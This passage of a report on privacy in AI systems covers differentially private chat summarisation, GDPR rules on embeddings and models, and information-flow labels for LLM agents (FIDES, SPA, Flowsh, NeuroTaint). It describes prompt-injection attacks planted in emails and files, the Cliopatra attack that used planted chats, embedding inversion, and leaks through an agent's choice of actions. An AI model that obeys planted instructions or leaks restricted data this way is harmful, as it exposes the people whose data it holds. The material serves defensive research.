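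1. A language model summarises each chat, and an embedding model turns the summary into a vector.
2. A clustering method with built-in noise picks the centres of the clusters, and Urania assigns each chat to the nearest centre.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that fall below a threshold.
4. For a sample of the chats in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords per chat from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent.
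5. A language model writes a summary of the cluster from those keywords alone. It never sees the chats.

The total privacy loss is the sum of the losses from choosing the centres, counting the chats and counting the keywords. The last step adds no privacy loss, because it only processes output that is already protected.

This protects against the attack in *Cliopatra*, which surrounded one real chat with planted ones. Differential privacy's guarantee holds even if an attacker wrote every other record in the database. The real chat can contribute at most five keywords, each adding one to a noisy count, and the planted instructions never reach the model that writes the summary. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't reliably extract a single record from such a system, though this is true only if ε is small.

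The guarantee covers one chat rather than one person, so the privacy loss for someone with ten chats is roughly ten times as large. It also assumes that the keyword list already exists. If the operator builds the list from the same private chats, the total privacy loss increases. If the operator uses public chats instead, the list may lack words for new topics.

Urania's guarantee makes its summaries less detailed. Suppose 200 people ask about the same unexpected side effect of a new drug. If the keyword list contains "medication" and "side effects" but not the drug or the symptom, the published summary will report that people asked about side effects of medication and omit the more interesting details. Small clusters disappear altogether. Noise can also lift an empty cluster above the threshold, in which case Urania picks keywords at random and the model writes a summary even though the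 cluster contains no chats.

Google's *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), which used Urania to study what people ask the company's image generator for, nevertheless reports that evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to ones made without privacy protection. Smooth, general summaries may well read better, but that preference does not measure whether a summary kept the fact an analyst needed, and the side effect would still be missing. Other researchers are now trying to lose less information. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with the same kind of guarantee, including Urania.

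### Which rules work on text

A minimum number of contributors is easy to require for summaries of many documents, as Clio does with its minimum cluster size. This rule doesn't help with a summary of one patient's record, which has only one contributor.

The p% rule has no direct equivalent for summaries, because nobody can measure what share of a sentence came from each document. A firm could approximate it by removing one document at a time, generating the summary again and looking for facts that disappear. In the *Cliopatra* attack, removing the target's chat would have made the disease disappear from the summary, exposing the problem even though the summary looked harmless. This test would be expensive for a large collection, because a model's wording varies between runs and the firm would need several runs for each document. But it could check a sample, or only the summaries it was about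 to publish.

Summaries can need complementary suppression too, but it is harder to apply to text than to a table. In a table, the office knows every sum that links a missing figure to the others and can calculate how much a reader could recover. A paragraph has no such list of links, so someone who deletes a chief executive's name from a summary has to remember that the job title identifies the same person.

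Differencing works on text as well as on figures. Suppose an assistant keeps a running summary of a team's absences and rewrites it whenever a record changes. A colleague who compares Monday's version with Tuesday's can see what a new record added, even if each version is vague enough to share on its own. Deleting a record also exposes it, because the sentence that disappears from the summary shows what the record contained. An assistant that checks only the latest version will miss both kinds of disclosure.

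Differential privacy suits text that a system can build from counts over many people, as Urania does. It cannot produce a useful summary of a single document, because a small ε requires the summary to be almost as likely from an empty database as from the document. The summary could then contain almost nothing from the document.

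## Does data-protection law treat derived data as personal data?

In the European Union, the law determines whether data is personal, whatever sensitivity label a firm chooses for it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm needs a legal ground for using personal data, has to tell people how it uses their data, and may have to delete it when they ask. These duties don't apply to anonymous data.

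The GDPR has no exemption for derived data. According to the law firm Keller and Heckman (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in C-579/21 that personal data includes all information "resulting from" the processing of data about an identifiable person. The GDPR therefore still covers a vector made from a patient's note, unless the vector no longer meets the definition of personal data.

### The identifiability test

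Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national privacy regulators, explains how to apply this definition in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

Information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. A medical record is about the patient. A car's service record is about the car, but it also relates to the mechanic if the garage uses it to judge the mechanic's productivity. Location data that a taxi company collects to plan routes relates to the drivers because it shows when they take breaks.

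A person is identifiable if someone can tell them apart from others and so treat them differently, even without knowing their name. On a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, "the person in a black suit who is walking a dog" identifies someone if only one person fits that description.

The test covers only "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone. A method doesn't count if it is impossible, if it takes disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if a law effectively prevents it. The chance of identification must be insignificant, but it need not be zero.

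The EDPB interprets these limits cautiously. A company that can't identify people itself still has the means to do so if it could easily hire a specialist. A contract that forbids re-identification is not equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can revise or ignore it. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people. It expects AI agents to make identification cheaper, and the $3 profiles in *Profiling for Pennies* suggest they already have.

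Anonymous data can become personal data again when identification methods improve, and whoever controls its use is then responsible for it. This change could happen to vectors protected only by added noise.

### Embeddings and summaries

A vector isn't anonymous just because people can't read it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) notes that information can relate to a person even when a machine-readable encoding hides the connection.

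If a clinic embeds the sentence "Priya has dialysis on Tuesday mornings" and deletes the text, it could hardly call the chance of identification insignificant, since attackers have recovered many sentences of this length from embeddings. A low recovery rate would not help much, because the EDPB counts a technique as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset.

The EDPB accepts that a technique doesn't identify anyone if the attacker can't tell which results are right. In its example, someone estimates the salary of every employee in an organisation and gets one right, but has no way to tell which. But an attacker inverting a stolen embedding can check each guess against the vector if they can query the embedding model.

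An embedding of a restaurant menu isn't personal data because it doesn't relate to a person. But if a dataset mixes personal and anonymous data and the firm doesn't handle them separately, the EDPB treats all of it as personal, much as the highest-label rule would.

A summary of one patient's record is personal data if, for example, it describes a 47-year-old woman with a rare disease in a small town and her neighbours might see it. For a summary of many people, the EDPB asks whether a reader could infer something about one identifiable person that depends on that person's own data. It suggests running the anonymisation process twice, once on the original data and once on the same data without anything about a given person, say John Smith. If an inference about Smith works equally well from both outputs, it comes from facts about the population at large, so it doesn't make the output personal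 data about him.

By this test, the average height of Lithuanian women is not personal data about Terry Gross. The *Cliopatra* summaries would count as personal data about the target, because the disease they mention came from the target's own chat. The test's comparison is similar to the one in differential privacy, but it applies to one inference at a time and doesn't limit the others.

Anonymising personal data is a use of that data, so a firm needs a legal ground for it. The EDPB also tells firms not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people can still be identified. Promising that vectors are "one-way" could be similarly misleading.

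### When is a trained model anonymous?

In Opinion 28/2024, requested by the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) concluded that a model trained on personal data can itself fall within the definition of personal data. Some models plainly contain personal data, such as one tuned to imitate a particular person's voice or one designed to answer questions about people in its training data. Other models may have personal data "absorbed" in their weights, so regulators must assess them case by case.

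For a model to count as anonymous, two probabilities must both be insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. the probability that someone extracts personal data about them directly from the model;
2. the probability that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident.

Filtering the model's answers reduces only the second probability, because someone who has the weights can run the model without the filter. A regulator may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one, but the firm still has to consider what would happen if the model leaked.

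The opinion lists evidence that regulators may look for:

- how the firm chose its sources and what it did to avoid collecting personal data;
- how it filtered the data, replaced names with codes, or otherwise reduced the personal data used in training;
- whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, such as differential privacy;
- what it did to stop answers from revealing training data;
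- audits or code reviews that show it built the model as planned;
- tests against known attacks, including membership inference, extraction of training text, and reconstruction, with details of who ran them, when and how;
- its risk assessments, any advice from its data protection officer, and what it told the organisations that use the model.

The EDPB doesn't treat any item on the list as conclusive, and it accepts other approaches that protect people equally well. It also cautions that passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. In practice, the firm has to prove that its model is anonymous, because a regulator may find that it has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance if its documents don't confirm that the measures were effective.

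The EDPB considers that if a firm trained a model unlawfully but then made it truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model. It would still apply to any personal data that users typed in.

### A recipient without the key

*EDPS v SRB*, a 2025 case, concerned *pseudonymised* data, in which codes or other substitutes replace names and someone keeps the information needed to restore the names. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Some of them complained that the SRB hadn't told them their data would go to Deloitte (Court of Justice of the EU, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data*, 2025).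 The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, upheld their complaint.

The Court of Justice of the EU rejected the European Data Protection Supervisor's argument that pseudonymised data is always personal as long as information that can identify people exists somewhere. It held that the comments the Single Resolution Board (SRB) shared with Deloitte were personal data for the SRB, which could match them to the people who wrote them, but not necessarily for Deloitte. Deloitte could treat the comments as anonymous only if it could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the commenters in other ways, such as by cross-checking other information.

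The SRB nevertheless lost on its duty to inform people. This duty arises when an organisation collects data, so the Court assessed it from the SRB's point of view. The Court then sent the case back to the lower court.

Suppose the clinic sends a vendor only the vectors of its patients' notes. If the vendor stores and searches them on the clinic's instructions, it is a *processor*, an organisation that handles personal data on another's behalf. According to the EDPB, data that is personal for the customer is also personal for its processor. So if the vectors are personal data for the clinic, they are personal data for the vendor too, even if the vendor could not recover the notes from them. Otherwise, the clinic could weaken its patients' protection by outsourcing the work. This rule probably applies to most firms that host vector databases.

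The vendor's own ability to identify people matters if the vendor decides why and how to use the vectors, for instance to improve its own products. It would then have to meet conditions like Deloitte's, which would be difficult with unprotected vectors of short texts. The SRB could keep its matching information from Deloitte, but the closest equivalent for a vector is the embedding model, and anyone can pay to use a commercial one. The vendor would have a stronger case if the recovered sentences identified nobody, or if the clinic encrypted the vectors and kept the key.

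If the vendor is reasonably likely to pass the vectors on, and can't rule out that the recipient could identify patients, the EDPB treats the vectors as personal data for the recipient and indirectly for the vendor too. The clinic has to tell patients that it shares their data, whether or not the vendor can identify them.

### When an inference is more sensitive than its source

The GDPR gives stricter protection to *special categories* of data, including data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. An organisation may not use such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

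In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), decided in 2022, the Court of Justice extended the GDPR's protection of special-category data to data that reveals a sensitive trait indirectly. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the head of a publicly funded organisation to declare private interests, and an ethics commission published part of the declarations online. These could include the name of a spouse or partner, which is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data but can reveal someone's sexual orientation. The Court held that publishing data that lets readers deduce someone's sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data.

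An output can therefore need more protection than any of its sources appear to need. A calendar entry that blocks out Priya's Tuesday mornings is ordinary personal data, but an assistant's note that she probably has dialysis is health data. The highest-label rule would miss this difference, as it did with the pharmacy's three Public tables. Under the judgment, a source such as a partner's name can also need the stricter protection before anyone has written down the inference. Before publishing its purchase log, the pharmacy would have to consider what the log reveals about Tom.

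The ruling could extend the sensitive label to more and more data. A capable model may be able to guess someone's religion from their shopping or their ethnicity from their name, and the judgment doesn't set a minimum probability for such guesses. In another case, C-252/21, which the EDPB quotes, the Court also held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item makes the whole set special-category data. Read broadly, the two rulings could put most large collections of text in this strictest legal category. A sensible limit would be to count only inferences reliable enough to affect how someone treats the person, but the Court has not adopted that rule.

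### The attempt to narrow the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data in its Digital Omnibus package. Data would not be personal for one organisation merely because another could identify the person it relates to. The Commission also wanted the power to set criteria for when pseudonymised data stops being personal.

The EDPB and the EDPS objected in February 2026. According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, they said that a definition should state what personal data is rather than what it isn't, and that the Commission should not decide how far the law reaches. Later that month, a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents member states, dropped both changes. The D9+ business federations (2026), which come from 11 countries, protested that this undermined some of the package's main simplifications.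 EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the removal on behalf of digital-rights groups.

In April, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) suggested a compromise that would keep the definition of personal data, move some of the existing explanation of identifiability into the binding text, and ask the EDPB for an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying people. The negotiating position that member states agreed on 21 October keeps the existing definition and adds a provision on pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position, which was holding up negotiations on the final law.

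The EDPB's guidance is also unsettled. Its anonymisation guidelines are a draft that was open for public comment until 30 October (Inside Privacy, *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation*, 2026). Its earlier draft on pseudonymisation, published in January 2025 before the SRB judgment, took the broader view that data remains personal if the organisation "or someone else" can link it back to a person (SCL, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, 2025).

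### Should the answer depend on who holds the data?

Supporters of a relative test, under which data is personal only for holders who can identify the people it describes, argue that it encourages effective safeguards. If a hospital removes names and alone keeps the key that links the records to them, the records are much safer for a research institute to hold. The hospital would have less reason to do this if the institute's duties stayed the same. *Context Is Not a Loophole*, an article in the newsletter digidata, argues that organisations would then keep using personal data under heavier and less transparent compliance arrangements.

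Supporters of a broad test want data to stay protected as long as anyone can reverse it. In *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPB warned that a relative test could let recipients share pseudonymised data, publish it or send it abroad without GDPR restrictions, even though the next holder might pose a risk that the recipient did not.

The relative test is better if regulators apply it as strictly as the EDPB proposes. Its rule on passing data to others addresses much of the objection. Also, a recipient who can't identify anyone has no practical way to answer a patient's request to see or delete their data. For ordinary embeddings of short personal texts, the two tests usually lead to the same result, because so many people can try to invert the embeddings.

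The relative test makes labelling harder. Pseudonymised records may be anonymous at the research institute and personal again when they return to the hospital. A label that said only "anonymous" would then be wrong at the hospital, so the label would have to record for whom the data is anonymous and what information that holder is assumed to lack.

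## Can sensitivity labels follow data through a language model?

A label specifying who may see data is useful only if it stays attached when a model turns the data into something else. The established way to do this in ordinary software is *information-flow control*, which attaches labels to data, carries them through each computation and blocks actions that would violate them. Liu's audience check keeps a private memory out of the model's input, whereas information-flow control lets the model read the memory but restricts where the resulting text can go.

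### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning published the standard model of information flow in 1976. In Girrens and Wang's summary (*SPA*, 2026), every value has a security class, and information may flow only where the order among the classes permits. The notation a ⊑ b means that label b is at least as restrictive as label a, so data labelled a may flow to a place labelled b.

Public, Internal and Restricted form a simple ranking, but Denning's model needs only a *partial order*, in which two labels can differ without either being stricter. Priya's dialysis records can therefore have a label that lets her doctor read them, and her salary a label that lets her bank read it, with neither label ranked above the other.

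When a computation uses two inputs labeled a and b, its output gets the *join* of those labels, written a ⊔ b. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. When labels are ranked, the join is the higher one, so the highest-label rule is a special case.

The labels take effect when the system is about to send data out, whether in an email, a call to a website or a write to a shared folder. The system first checks the data's label against whoever would receive it.

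Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the permitted readers. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol may read a sales forecast, while Bob, Carol and Dan may read a hiring plan. A summary of both documents gets the label:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Adding Alice to the summary's list of permitted readers would let her learn about the hiring plan, adding Dan would let him learn about the forecast, and removing anyone would exclude somebody who can already read both documents. The system would therefore allow an email of the summary to Bob but block one sent to both Bob and Dan.

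### Why everything in the context gets the same label

In an ordinary program, the instruction z = x + y shows that z depends only on x and y. A language model has no such instruction to show which data its answer depends on. It computes each token of the answer from its whole *context*, meaning all the text it has received so far in the session.

*GIF* (2026) points out that any token may weakly affect any later one. Methods for proving that a document had no effect on an answer are therefore either far too cautious or too slow to compute. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this an open problem and notes that for now a system can only assume that the output depends on every input. Under that assumption, the restaurant booking for six people would get the merger memo's label because the memo was in the context, even if it had no effect on the booking. Some researchers try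 to measure how much each input affected the output and drop the labels of inputs that had little effect, which is a form of downgrading.

An answer's citations aren't enough to determine which sources' labels it should inherit, either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the evidence that supports a conclusion from the steps that influenced it. An assistant may cite only the menu even though the memo determined what it wrote, in which case the label still has to account for the memo.

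### How an answer runs out of readers

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dan share one assistant, and it has read the forecast and the hiring plan. It then opens a salary review that only Alice and Dan may read:

{B, C} ∩ {A, D} = ∅

No one is allowed to read the assistant's next answer, even if the question was about the date of a public holiday. Joining labels never makes the result less strict, so this extreme form of label creep lasts until someone clears the assistant's context. If an assistant serves one person and opens only files that person is allowed to read, its user will always stay on the list of permitted readers, but the assistant may soon be unable to write to anyone else.

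The list of permitted readers can shrink quickly as files are added. If each of 100 employees had an independent 90% chance of being allowed to read any given file, the expected number of people allowed to read all n files would be 100 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 35 for ten files, 12 for twenty and one for 44. Real permissions tend to follow teams, so the list would shrink more slowly for work within a team and faster for work across several.

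Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, studied how far better design can reduce the loss of usefulness that labels cause in agent systems. They varied the structure of the systems and measured the loss. The number of components and the way tools were divided among them made a large difference, and the rank correlation between some structural features and the loss was as high as 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. But no design fully prevented the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems also need a way to lower labels.

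### FIDES: keeping restricted text out of the conversation

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES, a *planner* for AI agents. A planner is the program around the model that decides what text to send it and carries out the tool calls it asks for. The basic procedure is simple:

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions normally start with the most permissive label.
2. Each tool attaches a label to its result. One label can cover the whole result, or each field can have its own, such as the subject and body of an email.
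3. The planner joins the labels of all the messages in the context. The model's next response gets the combined label.
4. Before each tool call, the planner compares the labels on the data with a policy. An email may go out only if every recipient is among the permitted readers of its contents.

Ordinary code makes the comparison, so a model that ignores its instructions can't skip it. But with these steps alone, one restricted document limits everything the agent does afterwards.

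FIDES reduces this problem by hiding results in variables. If a tool result has a stricter label than the context, the planner stores it outside the conversation and shows the model only a name, such as "#read_file_0". The model can use that name in a later tool call, and the planner then fills in the real contents and checks the label on those contents.

Suppose a manager asks the assistant to send the merger memo to the company's chair and then book a restaurant. The assistant can send the memo without the model reading it, so the context keeps its permissive label and the booking can go ahead. If the manager wants a summary, a second model with no access to tools reads the variable holding the memo and writes the summary into another variable, which gets the joined label.

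The method works less well when the agent needs to read a document before choosing its next step. The model must then open the variable, which raises the label of the context. FIDES can also have the second model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and apply looser restrictions to that answer.

### What the labels cost in completed tasks

A FIDES label lists who may read the data and records whether it comes from a trusted source. The same joins and checks handle both parts. The label tracks trust because untrusted data may contain a prompt injection.

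Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks with attacks planted in emails, files and web pages. Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either planner. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

| Planner | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
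|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Adding checks to the ordinary planner cut the average task completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%. FIDES raised it to 50%, so its variables recovered only about a fifth of the loss. This was partly because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, often mixed up variable names or failed to use the second model. With OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering, FIDES's lead over the ordinary planner with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Other failures were intended, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

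These figures provide little evidence about confidentiality because, in the experiment, FIDES created variables only when data was untrusted, never because its list of readers was restricted. The results show that an agent can work with hidden variables, but not how many useful tasks confidentiality labels would block.

### What an observer can infer from an agent's choices

If the labels are correct, FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, meaning restricted data can't flow directly to anywhere unauthorized people could read it. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

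Suppose two prewritten messages to the restaurant are stored in variables labelled Public. One confirms Thursday's private room and the other cancels it. The assistant reads the merger memo and sends whichever message fits. The confidentiality check passes because neither message came from the memo. But anyone who sees the message and knows what the dinner was for can tell whether the merger is going ahead.

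*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticizes FIDES because programs can efficiently leak information through their control decisions. One choice between two messages reveals at most one bit, but twenty such choices can distinguish about a million possibilities. The paper proposes a programming language for agents with a proof of *noninterference*, a stronger guarantee that also covers such leaks.

Costa and colleagues deliberately do not try to prevent such leaks. In their system, doing so would more or less mean forbidding every action visible to outsiders once the agent has read anything confidential. They also do not cover leaks through clues such as timing.

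### SPA: checking the plan before reading anything

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, covers many of these choices by having the model write a complete plan before the agent reads any data. The plan is in a small language whose six kinds of step fetch stored results, call tools, process text, show output, branch and repeat. A checker then calculates the label of every value in the plan. If a tool would receive data that its policy doesn't allow, SPA rejects the whole plan. Otherwise, ordinary software carries out the plan exactly as written.

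To account for decisions, the checker keeps an extra label for the current point in the plan. When the plan branches on a fact from the merger memo, every step in both branches gets the memo's label as well as its own. SPA would reject a plan that confirms or cancels the restaurant booking depending on what the memo says. It does so before opening the memo, so the refusal can't reveal the contents.

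SPA also keeps labels between sessions by storing each result with its label and a short description. In a later session, the model that writes the plan sees the description but not the result. If the plan fetches the result, the result keeps its original label. Summaries inherit the labels of their inputs, so condensing a document doesn't lower its label.

In Priya's case, a private note about her dialysis would still be labeled private when the agent retrieved it for a group chat. The descriptions may be a weakness if several people share an agent, because they have no labels of their own. A description such as "Priya's dialysis appointments" could reveal that she is on dialysis without anyone opening the note.

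On AgentDojo, turning on the labels reduced successful attacks from 0.4% to zero, but it also reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. That looks like a poor trade-off, because writing the plan in advance had already stopped nearly all of the attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used hardly tests harmful content that stays in memory until a later session, one of the dangers stored labels should address.

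They also split the tasks into several requests, so that later requests depended on earlier results. The task completion rate fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, and 0.2% of attacks succeeded. At least two of the successful attacks came from runs in which SPA had already rejected the plan, so they are probably scoring errors. When an earlier result was available, plans retrieved it 89.9% of the time, which suggests that an agent can find what it needs from descriptions alone.

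As with FIDES, most of the lost tasks failed because a plan passed untrusted data to an action that required trusted data. SPA's confidentiality guarantee is stronger than that of FIDES because it covers branches and loops, but the drawbacks of that guarantee are still unmeasured.

### Flowsh: labels on files

Many agents work through a *shell*, a program that runs typed commands. This makes labels harder to track because one command can start several programs and open files that don't appear in it. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a shell that monitors what each command does.

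Flowsh runs the command in an isolated environment, records every file it opens and routes its web traffic through a monitor. It then calculates one label for the whole command:

label of command = label of context ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

Any file that the command creates or changes gets this label too. The file system stores the label with the file, so the label remains after the session ends or the computer restarts. Flowsh holds back changes to files until the command has finished and its label is known. It checks web requests before they are sent, because nobody can undo them. If the policy forbids an action, the user can still approve it.

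Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive system that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee that an action is safe, and with a simpler label system that treats every shell result as confidential and untrusted. The agents ran on GPT-6.2 Sol and made three attempts at each of 17 office tasks and the 89 command-line tasks in the Terminal-Bench test. A simulated approver always made the right decision. The table also shows how many tasks the agents completed when they couldn't ask for approval.

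| Measure | Permissive system | Simple labels | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks completed with approvals | 96.1% | 60.8% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed office task | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Office tasks completed without approvals | 94.1% | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
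| Terminal-Bench tasks completed without approvals | 77.9% | 21.3% | 61.8% |

Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals than the permissive system on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench. This matters because people stop reading approval requests when they are frequent. Kim and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that users of its coding assistant approve about 93% of them. Without approvals, all 51 attacks against the permissive system succeeded, and none of the 40 against Flowsh did.

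The unit of tracking strongly affects how often a system needs approval. Both systems completed 67.8% of Terminal-Bench with approvals, but the one with simple labels needed them over twenty times as often because it didn't track which files a command had opened.

However, Flowsh doesn't determine which of those files affected the result. It counts a file as an input if a program opens it, even if the program never reads it. It also ignores the order of events within a command. If a command formats a restaurant menu and then opens the merger memo, the menu gets the memo's label. Kim and colleagues accept this over-labelling so that they don't have to analyse each program's internal logic.

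The tested policy was also weaker than strict confidentiality, because it let confidential data go to any website if nothing untrusted had influenced the command. This stops an attacker who has planted instructions in a document, but not a model that sends the wrong file by mistake. Flowsh can enforce the stricter rule, though Kim and colleagues expect it to need more approvals. Even under the weaker rule, agents without an approver completed only 6 of the 27 runs that involved both confidential and untrusted data, but all 15 that involved confidential data from trusted sources.

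### NeuroTaint: reconstructing the flow afterwards

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a system that examines the log of an agent's work after the fact and estimates whether data from a given source reached a given action. It can therefore distinguish an answer that drew on that source from one that didn't, even when cautious labeling would give both the same label.

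NeuroTaint first builds a graph that links sources, tool calls and memories, including memories from earlier sessions. It then searches the text that the agent sent or saved for a unique marker it attached to the source, for strings of characters that overlap with the source, and for similar meaning, which it measures by comparing embeddings. For long sources, it also compares the text with each passage separately. If it finds no trace of the source, it prompts a language model to judge whether the agent would have taken the same action if the source had contained something neutral.

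Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios, half of which contained a real flow from source to action. They scored the results with F1, which combines *precision* P, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* R, the share of real flows that the system finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935, for an F1 of 0.928. A detector modelled on FIDES had an F1 of 0.522. It raised false alarms whenever a source and an action appeared on the same path, and it failed to track data between sessions.

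The gap overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. Since half the scenarios contained a flow, a detector that always raised an alarm would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The FIDES-style detector scored lower, so it was a weak baseline. FIDES was also designed to block forbidden actions, and for that purpose a false alarm is much less serious than a missed leak. On two older collections of attacks, the systems scored almost the same.

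Cai and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent in their main test. With two Claude models from early 2026, NeuroTaint's F1 fell to between 0.66 and 0.68, partly because those agents refused some of the attacks, so there was no flow to detect in those cases.

NeuroTaint can't guarantee that it will classify any particular flow correctly, because its result depends on similarity thresholds and on a model's prediction of what an agent would have done. It missed 13 of the 200 real flows, most of them after repeated paraphrasing or a delay in memory. That is accurate enough to help an investigator trace a leak or show a firm which of its tools lose labels. But a 6.5% miss rate is too high for NeuroTaint alone to decide that an answer no longer needs the merger memo's label, and the audit finds a leak only after the email has been sent.

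### Who writes the first label?

FIDES, SPA and Flowsh carry labels forward, but someone has to assign the first ones. Girrens and Wang say that wrong labels or policies can make SPA reject safe work or allow unsafe work. Most firms have large collections of unlabelled files.

One solution is to infer the labels. Costa and colleagues treat an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and acknowledge that the email may since have been shared more widely, in which case the label is merely too strict. A label that is too permissive is worse. If someone sends the merger memo to the wrong person, the inferred label lists that person as a permitted reader, and every summary of the email inherits the mistake.

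Another solution is a cautious default. In one example configuration for Flowsh, only the user may read an unlabelled file. This is safe but creates label creep from the start. *APPA* (2026) delays the decision instead. Its labels record the restrictions established so far and list the sources that nobody has labelled yet. Unlabelled data can then pass through intermediate steps without blocking the agent too early, and people only have to label the data that reaches an exit.

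### How much should one label cover?

Labelling smaller pieces of information leaves more of it usable. If Priya's note has one label for "away on Tuesday mornings" and another for the reason, a scheduling assistant can use the first fact without the second. Girrens and Wang suggest labelling individual fields to recover some of the tasks that SPA blocks. But ordinary text has no fields. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using existing boundaries, such as those between messages or between passages from different websites.

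Fine-grained labels help only if the system selects the right pieces before the model reads them. Once both halves of Priya's note are in the context, the answer gets the labels of both. A firm that labels every sentence but retrieves whole documents would gain almost nothing from the labels.

### A restriction that no input had

Even perfect tracking would not have protected Tom Okafor, because a reader could deduce his diabetes from the pharmacy's three Public tables. Joining labels can produce a new list of readers, such as {B, C} in the earlier example, but the new list excludes only people who were already excluded from at least one input. Nobody is excluded from a Public table, so anything derived only from Public tables is also labeled Public.

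SPA lets an owner add the missing restriction in one place, the minimum label that each tool has for its output. These minimums exist because some tools return sensitive data even when their inputs are Public. The pharmacy could give its record-matching tool a minimum of Confidential, so that any table that links customers to purchases would start with that label. But someone would have to recognise the danger and set the minimum in advance. The minimum also wouldn't help if a model read all three tables and matched the customer numbers itself, without calling the tool.

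## When may an output carry a lower label than its sources?

Joining labels can only make them stricter, so a system that never lowers a label could not send the restaurant booking once the assistant had read the merger memo. Ordinary software has the same problem. Sabelfeld and Sands (2009), in *Declassification*, give the example of a password checker. Even a failed login reveals that the secret is not the password that was tried. Banning every flow from secret data to public output would rule out this program, as well as one that publishes the average of confidential salaries.

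Every useful system therefore needs some downgrading. The danger is that someone uses a permitted release to extract more than the owner intended.

### What, who, where and when

Sabelfeld and Sands sort the rules for downgrading by what information the system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when.

A rule that addresses only one of these questions can fail. Suppose a shop may log up to four digits of a customer's card number with each purchase. The rule limits how many digits the shop releases but not who chooses them. An attacker who can choose them can pick a different four each time and have all sixteen after four purchases.

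A company could answer all four questions for the restaurant booking. The booking may contain the date, the time and the number of guests. The office manager approves it, and no text inside a document can trigger or change it. It leaves only through the booking tool, and only after the dinner is confirmed.

Who controls the release is a pressing question for AI agents because an attacker could trigger one through prompt injection. Under *robust declassification*, an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches it. Costa and colleagues get a form of this by allowing an agent to take consequential actions only if nothing untrusted has influenced it. When this condition holds, they assume that any release of confidential data is intentional, although the model can still misread a trusted request.

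### Rewriting the answer without the restricted source

One way to justify a lower label is to show that the answer didn't need the restricted document. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, do this as follows:

1. The system retrieves a set of documents C for a request x, and the model writes a draft answer y.
2. The system picks a less restrictive label and sets aside every document that this label doesn't cover, which leaves a smaller set S.
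3. It calculates how likely the model would have been to write the same draft after reading only S.
4. If the draft is still likely enough, the system tries even less restrictive labels.
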